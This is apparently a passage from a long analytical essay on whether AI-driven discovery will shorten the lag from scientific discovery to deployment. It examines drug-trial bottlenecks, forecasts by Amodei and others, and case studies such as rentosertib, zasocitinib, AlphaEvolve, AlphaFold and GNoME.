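In practice, developers would test the most promising drugs first and abandon the rest, rather than test them in order of arrival, so a shortage of testing would show up mainly as drugs that nobody ever tried in patients. The system could still be badly overloaded. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei puts the typical time for a drug candidate to get through the regulatory pipeline at 7 to 8 years in both the United States and Europe, and expects AI to "jam or overload" the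 system unless governments reform it.

Better selection of drug candidates would increase approvals, but would not quite double them if phase III capacity stayed the same. At recent success rates, about 15 of every 100 drugs that enter trials reach phase III and 8 win approval. If AI picked only candidates that worked but hospitals could still run only 15 phase III trials, at most 15 drugs would win approval. Most of the failures that AI prevented would have happened before phase III, so preventing them would not free up any phase III trials.

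Drugs with larger effects would ease the shortage more, because they need smaller trials. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The patients who now fill 15 phase III trials could then fill about 60. The 1,000-patient trial in the earlier example would need about 250 patients. Recruiting them would take about six months instead of 25, and the trial would end after two and a half years instead of four.

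### Waiting for other discoveries

Faster discovery can shorten part of the lag even if no later stage speeds up. Sometimes a discovery can't be used until another is made, as when CRISPR researchers needed the DNA sequences of more viruses. If discoveries come ten times as fast, such waits should fall to roughly a tenth of their length. If these waits made up 6 of the 20 years in the example, the lag would fall to 14.6 years.

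This works only if the missing piece is a discovery. Potter found that the last piece an invention needed was far more often another technology. Technologies arrive at the deployment rate, which in the first example has only slightly more than doubled by year 10. Waits for other technologies would therefore shorten later than waits for other discoveries, and by less at first.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take this argument further in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*. They think the main obstacle to medical progress is the size of the world economy. Nobody could have mass-produced an MRI scanner in 1925, however much they spent on medical research. The scanner's magnet needs liquid helium, which had no reliable plants or distribution networks until the mid-20th century. The sensitive radio electronics it needs were highly underdeveloped until the 1940s, and affordable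 computers that could turn the signals into images arrived in the 1970s. On their view, AI would therefore help medicine most by supplying labour for the whole economy.

The MRI example is convincing, but their other example, penicillin, is less so. They attribute its mass production to wartime industrial expansion and to expertise from making explosives, aviation fuel and rubber. The war certainly helped, but the decisive methods came from earlier work on fermentation, and production took up only about 4 of the 16 years before penicillin went on general sale.

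The argument also applies better to some treatments than to others. Barnett and colleagues have in mind technologies such as nanomedicine that repairs cells, which might need whole new industries, whereas a new pill can often use existing factories and pharmacies. The three run Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI to do software engineering, so they have a commercial interest in the view that AI should spread through the whole economy.

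### A false sign of shorter lags

During a surge in discoveries, lags would seem to shrink even if they had not. Suppose the discovery rate grew steadily, tenfold every decade, or about 26% a year. The lags in the example would still average 20 years from discovery to deployment. But someone who traced new technologies back to their discoveries would find an average of only 9.3 years, because recent discoveries would greatly outnumber old ones. This is the growth effect described earlier for patents, at a much higher growth rate.

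A single tenfold jump would have a similar but temporary effect. The average lag, traced back from new technologies, would fall from 20 years to about 13 by year 10, then climb back towards 20 over the following decades. A journalist looking at that year's new products, or a company looking at its own, might wrongly conclude that AI had cut the time from laboratory to market by a third.

Tracking the discoveries made in a single year avoids this mistake. In the example, 2% are in use after 5 years and 14% after 10, whether scientists make a hundred discoveries that year or a thousand. If the mean lag had really fallen to 9.2 years, the shares would be about 18% and 63%. The difference would be clear after five years, as long as somebody had listed the discoveries at the start and judged their quality by the same standard as before.

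### The case for a century of progress in a decade

The best-known forecast of much faster discovery comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he meant millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed and able to direct experiments.

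Amodei argues that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are methods for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR. He thinks talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same people often make several, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries came years after they were first possible. Most do not depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.

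He accepts that experiments take time and that researchers have to repeat some of them, so he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in a single year. But he treats the delay as roughly constant. If ten projects run in parallel and each takes three years, all ten finish after three years.

His CRISPR example is weaker than he suggests. He writes that people had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. For much of that time, the main obstacle was a lack of viral DNA sequences, which more intelligence alone could not have supplied.

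The forecast covers both discoveries and results for patients, such as eliminating most cancer and preventing Alzheimer's, so it depends heavily on the lag between discovery and deployment. The table below assumes a steady discovery rate throughout the decade and a lag distribution with the same shape as before.

| Mean lag from discovery to deployment | Share of the decade's discoveries in use when it ends |
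|---|---|
| 20 years | 4% |
| 9.2 years | 23% |
| 5 years | 51% |
| 2 years | 80% |
| 1 year | 90% |

Amodei expects a result near the bottom of this table. He attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that add a few months of life, because detecting a small benefit takes large studies. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA Covid-19 vaccines in nine months. He thinks a decade would be long enough, with about a year per drug and a few attempts at each.

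If the forecast is right about the year, the rest of it is plausible. But the Covid-19 vaccines were an unusually favourable case because the platform already existed and the infection was very common. A drug to prevent a disease that develops over 20 years has neither advantage.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel often duplicate work. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches that of humans.

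They acknowledge that experiments, equipment and drug trials would slow progress, and raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for this. They argue that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best possible experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that overall progress is an average, so very fast fields can make up for slow ones.

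The 10,000-fold figure depends on extra thinking substituting for missing experiments. In Jones's model, it can do so only to a limited extent. If more than about half of human research tasks need a laboratory, even infinite thinking produces less than a tenfold gain. Neither side has measured what share of tasks need one in most fields, so this is probably the most useful thing to find out.

Jones also disputes the averaging argument, because the economy has bottlenecks of its own. Once a product is very cheap, making it cheaper does little for living standards, and growth comes to depend on the products that improve slowly. Health is similar, since a cure for heart disease does not protect anyone from dementia. Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the average, patients would benefit little if most of the century's progress were in mathematics and computer science.

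Their century of progress also counts technologies as they are developed, and people would still have to produce and adopt them. They expect robots to speed this up by building factories and more robots, but concede that it would start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first robots.

### More papers without more progress

All these calculations assume that AI raises the number of discoveries of a given quality. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, doubt that more research output means more discoveries. Scientists published 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but the rate of progress, by the available measures, has stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up paper production to adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a toll booth.

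Their explanation is that scientists can read only so much. When a field publishes more papers, its scientists concentrate on the ones that are already well known, and an unusual idea is more likely to be overlooked. Universities also reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, which encourages safe projects. AI would make it easier to write papers on such projects.

On this view, AI could leave the discovery rate unchanged and make the lag longer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one figure directly related to the lag. The share of Nobel-winning discoveries published in the previous 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. This could mean that scientists are making fewer great discoveries or taking longer to recognise them. It could also reflect a growing backlog of deserving work, since the number of prizes has hardly changed.

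Errors are also a concern. Mistakes in using machine learning have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies more strongly to AI that helps people write more of the same papers than to AI that reads them, because the limit on attention is a human one. An AI system that searched the whole literature might have shown Mojica the Japanese CRISPR paper at once. They accept that AI could help find errors, but think journals and funders would have to reward such work. Human attention would also remain scarce later, because people still decide which findings to turn into products.

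The two also argue that AI itself will spread slowly, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. The history of electric motors in factories supports this. If they are right, the discovery rate would rise gradually as laboratories learned to use AI, instead of jumping at year 0 as in the first example, and deployment would rise even later.

### Whether better drugs would mean faster trials

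Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster clinical trials, challenges Amodei's one-year figure. In her 2026 Asimov Press essay, *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, she distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed. AI may design drugs that are more likely to work, but doctors still have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them.

Her best evidence comes from drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests in rats predict unusually well which of these drugs will work, so about 84% of phase III trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials, which suggests that better candidates alone are not enough to get more drugs developed. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost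 of $500 million to $1 billion.

This shows that a high success rate does not by itself make trials short or cheap. The cost of trials is a less certain explanation for the lack of new drugs, because doctors already have several cheap osteoporosis treatments, which probably makes a new one less profitable. Amodei's argument about larger effects could also still hold. Testing a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would take far fewer patients than testing one that prevented a third of them, although researchers would still have to wait for some fractures in the comparison group.

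Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research. The FDA bases about 92% of blood cancer approvals on early signs of benefit, compared with only about half of solid tumour approvals. Private companies invested 112% more in blood cancers. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Slow trials therefore affect which drugs exist as well as when they arrive, and a surge of AI-designed drugs might go mostly to diseases where trials give results quickly.

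One of the three main proposals for shortening the wait itself is to measure a *surrogate endpoint*, an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial might measure bone density instead of fractures. If this cut follow-up from four years to one, the 9.2-year lag in the earlier example would fall to 6.2 years, and the share of the decade's discoveries in use at its end would rise from 23% to about 41%. But a treatment can improve the sign without helping the patient.

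Both Amodei and Teslo want more surrogate endpoints, and AI could help find them. But getting regulators to accept one can be slow. It took 12 years for bone density, a delay Teslo blames on scattered trial data, weak funding and an opaque approval process rather than on missing science.

Amodei also suggests that AI simulations could predict toxic effects well enough to replace some animal tests, choose doses more accurately, and create synthetic control arms, which stand in for some of the patients who would otherwise receive the comparison treatment. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept these methods, so that nobody has to keep running unnecessary tests once the methods work.

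A reader commenting at Asimov Press suggests that trials might take only a couple of years if accurate simulations or laboratory-grown organs could test a drug a hundred times as fast as a trial and predict its effects in people with 99% certainty. The reader adds that few people would insist on 15 years of follow-up if every patient with a chronic disease were healthy within months.

The difficulty is getting to 99%. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a large, clean collection of shapes that biologists had already measured. No such collection exists for how cancers develop in living people, and researchers could gather much of the data only as fast as people fall ill and recover. The simulations meant to shorten trials would therefore depend on data from trials. Simulation could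 still work, but this suggests that the time savings would come late in the decade and reach well-studied diseases first.

Smaller improvements are closer. The University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer’s medicines* describes an AI model that predicts whether people with early memory problems will develop Alzheimer's, and how quickly, three times as accurately as standard clinical assessments. Researchers could run smaller, cheaper trials by using it to recruit the patients most likely to benefit.

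The remaining proposal is to change the rules for early trials. For most of these trials in Australia, researchers need approval from an ethics committee and then only notify the national regulator. American researchers generally need permission from the FDA as well. According to industry people Teslo interviewed informally, Australian trials start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. She wants the United States to adopt a similar system, partly because more early trials would supply the human data that AI needs. This would shorten the early part of drug development but not the long trials at the end.

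In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) cites China as evidence that trial speed matters. Chinese companies now account for more than half of large Western drug companies' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago. But China also trained many more scientists and spent far more on research in those years, so faster trials are only one possible cause.

She also says the scientists who treated baby KJ have all the science they need to help the next child, but cannot easily do so because of manufacturing costs, which regulations help to raise. The FDA's draft guidance on personalised gene editing would let developers skip some repeated testing, but somebody would still have to make and pay for each new version.

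## What has happened so far to discoveries made with AI

By the autumn of 2026, AI had shortened the early years of drug discovery at several companies, but no molecule designed with AI had been approved as a drug. Some algorithms found by AI were in use within months. Researchers had quickly adopted protein structures predicted by AI, but few materials proposed by AI had got beyond the laboratory. Most of these discoveries are less than ten years old, so many would not have been deployed yet even at the usual pace.

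### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The drug developer Insilico Medicine used its own AI software to choose both the drug's target and its molecule.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked. One program ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, maps of how genes and proteins interact, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers limited the search to one class of enzymes and favoured targets that were new and easy for a small molecule to reach. The enzyme TNIK ranked first. Other scientists had linked it to processes that cause scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.

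A second program then proposed molecules to fit TNIK's shape, which other researchers had already measured. Chemists chose which to make and test. The early versions dissolved poorly and broke down too fast in liver tests, so the team had to improve them to arrive at rentosertib.

The later dates below come from Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) and from *Preliminary phase 2a readout for a novel drug*, a post about the earlier trial. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first phase III dose on 9 September.

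| Date | Stage | Years since the target |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK as a target | 0 |
| About mid-2021 | It chooses a molecule for preclinical testing | 1.5 |
| By mid-2022 | Phase I begins | Up to 2.5 |
| April 2023 | Phase IIa starts enrolling patients | 3.3 |
| August 2024 | The last phase IIa patient finishes | 4.7 |
| September 2026 | The first patient takes the drug in phase III | 6.7 |
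| December 2029 | First phase III results (planned) | 10 |
| September 2030 | Approval (hoped for) | 10.7 |

The early stages were fast. Rentosertib took at most 2.5 years to reach its first trial, compared with the roughly four to seven years implied by OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026), which gives 12 to 15 years from research to approval, with a median of 8.3 years in trials. Finding a molecule for preclinical testing usually takes 2.5 to 4 years according to Insilico Medicine (2026), and 3 to 5 according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

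The trials are no faster than usual. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, told reporters that after the preclinical work "you're moving with the speed of traffic". If everything goes to plan, rentosertib will win approval at least eight years after phase I began, which is about the industry median.

Insilico's phase III trial will follow 320 patients for a year each. The company expects to need about 50 hospitals and 26 months to recruit them, so each hospital would enrol one patient every four months. Doubling the number of hospitals could shorten recruitment by about a year. Two years had already passed between the end of phase IIa and the first phase III dose, longer than phase IIa itself took.

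It is still unclear whether the drug works. After 12 weeks in the phase IIa trial, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising because lung capacity normally declines in people with the disease. But the trial divided 71 patients among four groups, and its main purpose was to test safety.

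### What "AI-designed" means for other treatments

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. It blocks the enzyme TYK2, which was already a known drug target. The drug company Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger began working on it together in 2016. TYK2 closely resembles three related enzymes, and blocking those could cause side effects. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* explains that the team used large-scale physics-based simulations to find molecules that would affect only TYK2. The team later switched to a different part of the enzyme after other researchers published promising data.

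Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed depends partly on the definition. A manager at Takeda, which now owns the drug, told Dermatology Times that AI greatly increased the number of compounds the researchers could design and screen. But much of the work consisted of calculating physical forces, which is quite different from using a model trained on data to design a molecule.

In June 2026, zasocitinib beat Sotyktu, an older TYK2 drug, in a head-to-head trial (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu. The trial's lead investigator, Stein Gold, attributes the difference partly to how selectively each drug blocks TYK2 (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). The simulations were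 meant to improve this selectivity.

The FDA expects to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Approval then would come about 11 years after Nimbus and Schrödinger started and more than four years after Sotyktu went on sale. In this case, computer design has so far produced a better drug but has not obviously saved time.

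AI can also find new uses for existing drugs. In February 2020, researchers using software from the company BenevolentAI suggested that baricitinib, an arthritis pill, might help people with Covid-19. The FDA authorised it for emergency use that November and fully approved it for Covid-19 in May 2022. Going from suggestion to full approval took only 27 months because the drug was already on the market and doctors knew its side effects. Penicillin fermentation and the laser's flash lamp were similar cases of a fast second use.

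Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, describe a phase III trial of a cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck in which AI chooses targets in each patient's tumour. Patients also receive an existing cancer drug, and the trial met its goals for keeping them free of recurrence. Because AI is part of making every dose, it could shorten the wait for an individual patient even if the treatment took as long as any other to develop.

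### Success rates in trials

Faster discovery would matter more if AI-designed drugs also failed less often. By late 2023, AI-focused companies and their partners had brought 75 molecules into trials, and 67 were still being tested, according to figures that OpenAI quotes. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counts the results available by then.

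| Phase | AI-discovered molecules that succeeded | Industry average, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one in phase I. The difference may be exaggerated, because the industry figure counts as failures even drugs that companies dropped for business reasons. Phase I mainly tests safety, so AI may be helping chemists avoid harmful molecules. The phase II result is weak evidence about whether AI helps. If AI made no difference and each drug had a 29% chance of success, four or more out of ten would still succeed about a third of the time.

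The best-known recent assessment is a 2026 Perspective article in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, led by the chemist Andreas Bender. It calls the evidence that AI has had a clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz (2026), a co-author, explains the reasoning in *AI in Drug R&D*. The Perspective reviews the field and models drug development as a whole, but it does not follow a fixed sample of AI-designed drugs from start to finish. It is therefore better evidence that nobody has demonstrated a benefit than that no benefit exists.

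In the article's model, equal improvements in speed, cost or success have very different effects depending on the stage at which they occur. Raising the success rate in trials is most valuable, especially in phase II. At the industry averages above, doubling the phase II success rate would double the number of approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials, provided the extra phase III trials could be run. But most AI work has gone into finding molecules that bind to a target, because data for that task are plentiful.

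Databases already contain more than a million molecules known to have biological activity, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market, according to Scientific Computing World's *Why the AI drug revolution hasn't delivered*. A useful drug must also reach the right tissue, avoid harmful side effects and treat the disease. In an MIT project described in the article, AI generated millions of possible antibiotics. Of the 24 that the team made and tested, seven killed bacteria selectively, and one of those seven cleared infections in mice. That is an impressive yield, but the antibiotics had not yet reached human trials.

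Choosing the right target may be the harder problem. Shaywitz cites an analysis by Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro. It found that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The number of new targets entering development each year had fallen sharply, even though the total number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in a decade. Rentosertib is unusual because AI helped to choose an unfamiliar target, so its phase III trial will test the choice of target as well as the molecule.

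Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, told Scientific Computing World that AI might in some cases cut drug development from ten years to nine. The early stages of rentosertib's development suggest a somewhat larger reduction, perhaps 1.5 to 4.5 years. But rentosertib is Insilico's most advanced drug, so it may not be typical, and nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without AI.

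### Changes to American trial and approval rules

The FDA changed several rules in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. In February its commissioner, Marty Makary, and another senior official, Vinay Prasad, announced in the New England Journal of Medicine that the agency would normally require one main trial plus supporting evidence before approval, instead of two main trials. The FDA had already approved many drugs based on one trial.

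Companies often run two phase III trials at the same time, so dropping one may save more money than time. The benefit could be larger if AI produced far more drugs than hospitals could test, because each dropped trial would leave more patients and doctors available for trials of other drugs.

The FDA's guidance on personalised gene editing could save more time per treatment, but it was still a draft in December 2026.

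Even an instant FDA decision would save less than a year on average, because the average review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Zasocitinib has a priority review, which aims for a decision about four months sooner than a standard review. OpenAI reports that trials, unlike reviews, became longer, rising from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018.

AI may help with the trials themselves. In December 2025 the FDA approved an AI tool called AIM-NASH for assessing liver disease in drug trials, the first such tool to pass its qualification process. OpenAI, which sells AI to drug researchers, quotes an estimate that AI could cut the time spent in trials by more than 20%, which would save about a year and eight months for the median drug. Nobody has yet shown a saving of that size across a large group of trials.

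### Algorithms

An algorithm can go from discovery to use much faster than a drug because its users can test it on a computer and install it as software. One example comes from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. In this system, a language model proposes changes to a program, other software scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

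AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When Google announced the result, it said that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Google did not say when AlphaEvolve found the rule. AlphaEvolve uses the Gemini family of language models, which first appeared 17 months before the announcement, so the rule probably went into use within about five months of being found.

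Google used the rule before reporting it publicly, so the lag measured from the first public report is negative. This could become common if companies make more discoveries with AI and use them internally. Studies that start from published papers would miss these fast cases or record them with the wrong date.

The conditions for deployment were close to ideal. Google owned the data centres and could test the rule against records of past jobs before trying it on real ones. The rule was a short piece of code that engineers could read and, if necessary, remove. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. This is another case in which the other steps in a process limited the benefit of improving one.

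Two mathematical results from October 2026 are much harder to use. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives faster algorithms for two classic problems, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The second, APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the number of steps must grow at least roughly as n² for the first and n³ for the second, where n is the size of the list or network.

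The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For 3SUM, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of

n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

| Numbers in the list | Factor by which the steps fall |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.011 |
| 1 billion | 1.017 |
| About 10^376 | 2 |

For a billion numbers, the saving is less than 2%, and the formula leaves out any extra work in each step of the new algorithm, which could easily exceed the saving. Halving the number of steps would require a list with vastly more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

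The discovery is important because many other results about how hard problems are to compute relied on the old assumptions. It could also lead to better algorithms. Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices lowered the exponent in the running time from 3 to about 2.81, enough to make it useful for some large matrices. But counting the 3SUM result and Google's scheduling rule equally would be a poor way to predict how much new technology will come from AI discoveries.

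### Protein structures

Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, AlphaFold 2, proved accurate in 2020. The company later released more than 200 million predicted structures. According to OpenAI, a drug discovery team that might once have waited months for specialists to work out a structure can now get a prediction in minutes.

A 2025 study by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, compared scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with similar scientists who did not. According to OpenAI's summary, those who used AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimentally measured protein structures. Papers linked to AlphaFold were also about twice as likely as others to be cited in clinical articles.

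This study has a comparison group, which makes it some of the best evidence that AI has increased scientific output. But the scientists chose whether to use AlphaFold, and the most productive groups may have been the quickest to try it. A citation in a clinical article also comes well before any benefit to patients.

It is too early to judge AlphaFold by patents, because the main AlphaFold 2 paper appeared in 2021. At the pace Ke found for biomedicine, only about a fifth of the papers that patents eventually cite would be cited within five years, so most of the patents that will build on AlphaFold research may not exist yet.

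AlphaFold has had less direct influence on the most advanced drugs developed with AI than its fame might suggest. Rentosertib's designers used structures of TNIK measured in the laboratory, and work on zasocitinib began four years before AlphaFold 2. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind, is now using a later version of AlphaFold to design drugs.

### Materials

AI has proposed far more materials than laboratories have made. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were likely to be stable. Other researchers had made 736 of them without using GNoME's predictions. This suggests that the predictions were often right, but it does not show how quickly laboratories act on them.

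The same week, a team in Berkeley, California reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues checked the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Many of its products were known compounds that the automated analysis had misidentified, so people still had to work out what the robots had made.

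A randomised comparison would help settle how much AI speeds up this work. Piper (2026) recounts in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?* that a paper by a doctoral student at MIT, which seemed to provide such a comparison, was a fraud. The paper claimed that scientists at a large American company discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool.

A useful new material may still take a long time to reach the market, because somebody has to make it cheaply, show that it lasts and fit it into a product. Even lithium-ion batteries and LEDs took 10 to 30 years to get from prototype to mass market.

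### Following discoveries forward

The AI discoveries known so far are a misleading sample because the fastest ones appear first. Suppose companies had started 100 AI drug projects every year from 2020 to 2025, and that half took two years to reach a first trial while half took six. By the end of 2026, 250 of the two-year projects would have reached trials, but only 50 of the six-year projects. The average lag among those 300 projects would be 2.7 years, although the average for all 600 would be four years.

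Companies also choose which timelines to publish. Insilico reports that it took an average of 12 to 18 months to choose a molecule for preclinical testing, and by July 2026 it had chosen 31. This average across many projects is much better evidence than a single success, but it leaves out any project that never produced a suitable molecule. Exscientia, another AI drug company, became known for designing a molecule in under 12 months, but its partner dropped that drug after phase I.

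The drugs in late trials also came from older AI. Researchers designed zasocitinib and rentosertib before ChatGPT existed, so they cannot show what the models of 2026 can do. At rentosertib's pace, a target that AI identified at the end of 2026 would lead to phase II results in 2031 and approval in 2037. If lags are shrinking, the following measures should show it sooner.

| Measure | Recent figure | When discoveries from 2026 could show a change |
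|---|---|---|
| Share of new algorithms in use within a year | No reliable count | 2027 |
| Time from drug target to first human trial | About 4 to 7 years | 2028 or 2029 |
| Phase II success rate | 29% | About 2031 |
| Share of papers that patents cite within five years | About a fifth of those ever cited, in biomedicine | 2031 |
| Time from research to drug approval | 12 to 15 years | Mid-2030s |

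In medicine, the time to a first human trial is likely to change first, because AI has its largest known effect on the work before that trial. It is also the easiest figure to misread. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) describes discovery as the first four years of a decade or more of research and development, so halving it would shorten the whole path by a fifth at most. Shorter waits between trials would better indicate that the rest of the path was speeding up.

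These measures are reliable only if researchers follow every project forward from its start, including the failures. Public trial registers already make this possible from the first human trial onward. But companies usually keep private the dates when they choose their targets, and AI appears to save the most time before human trials begin.
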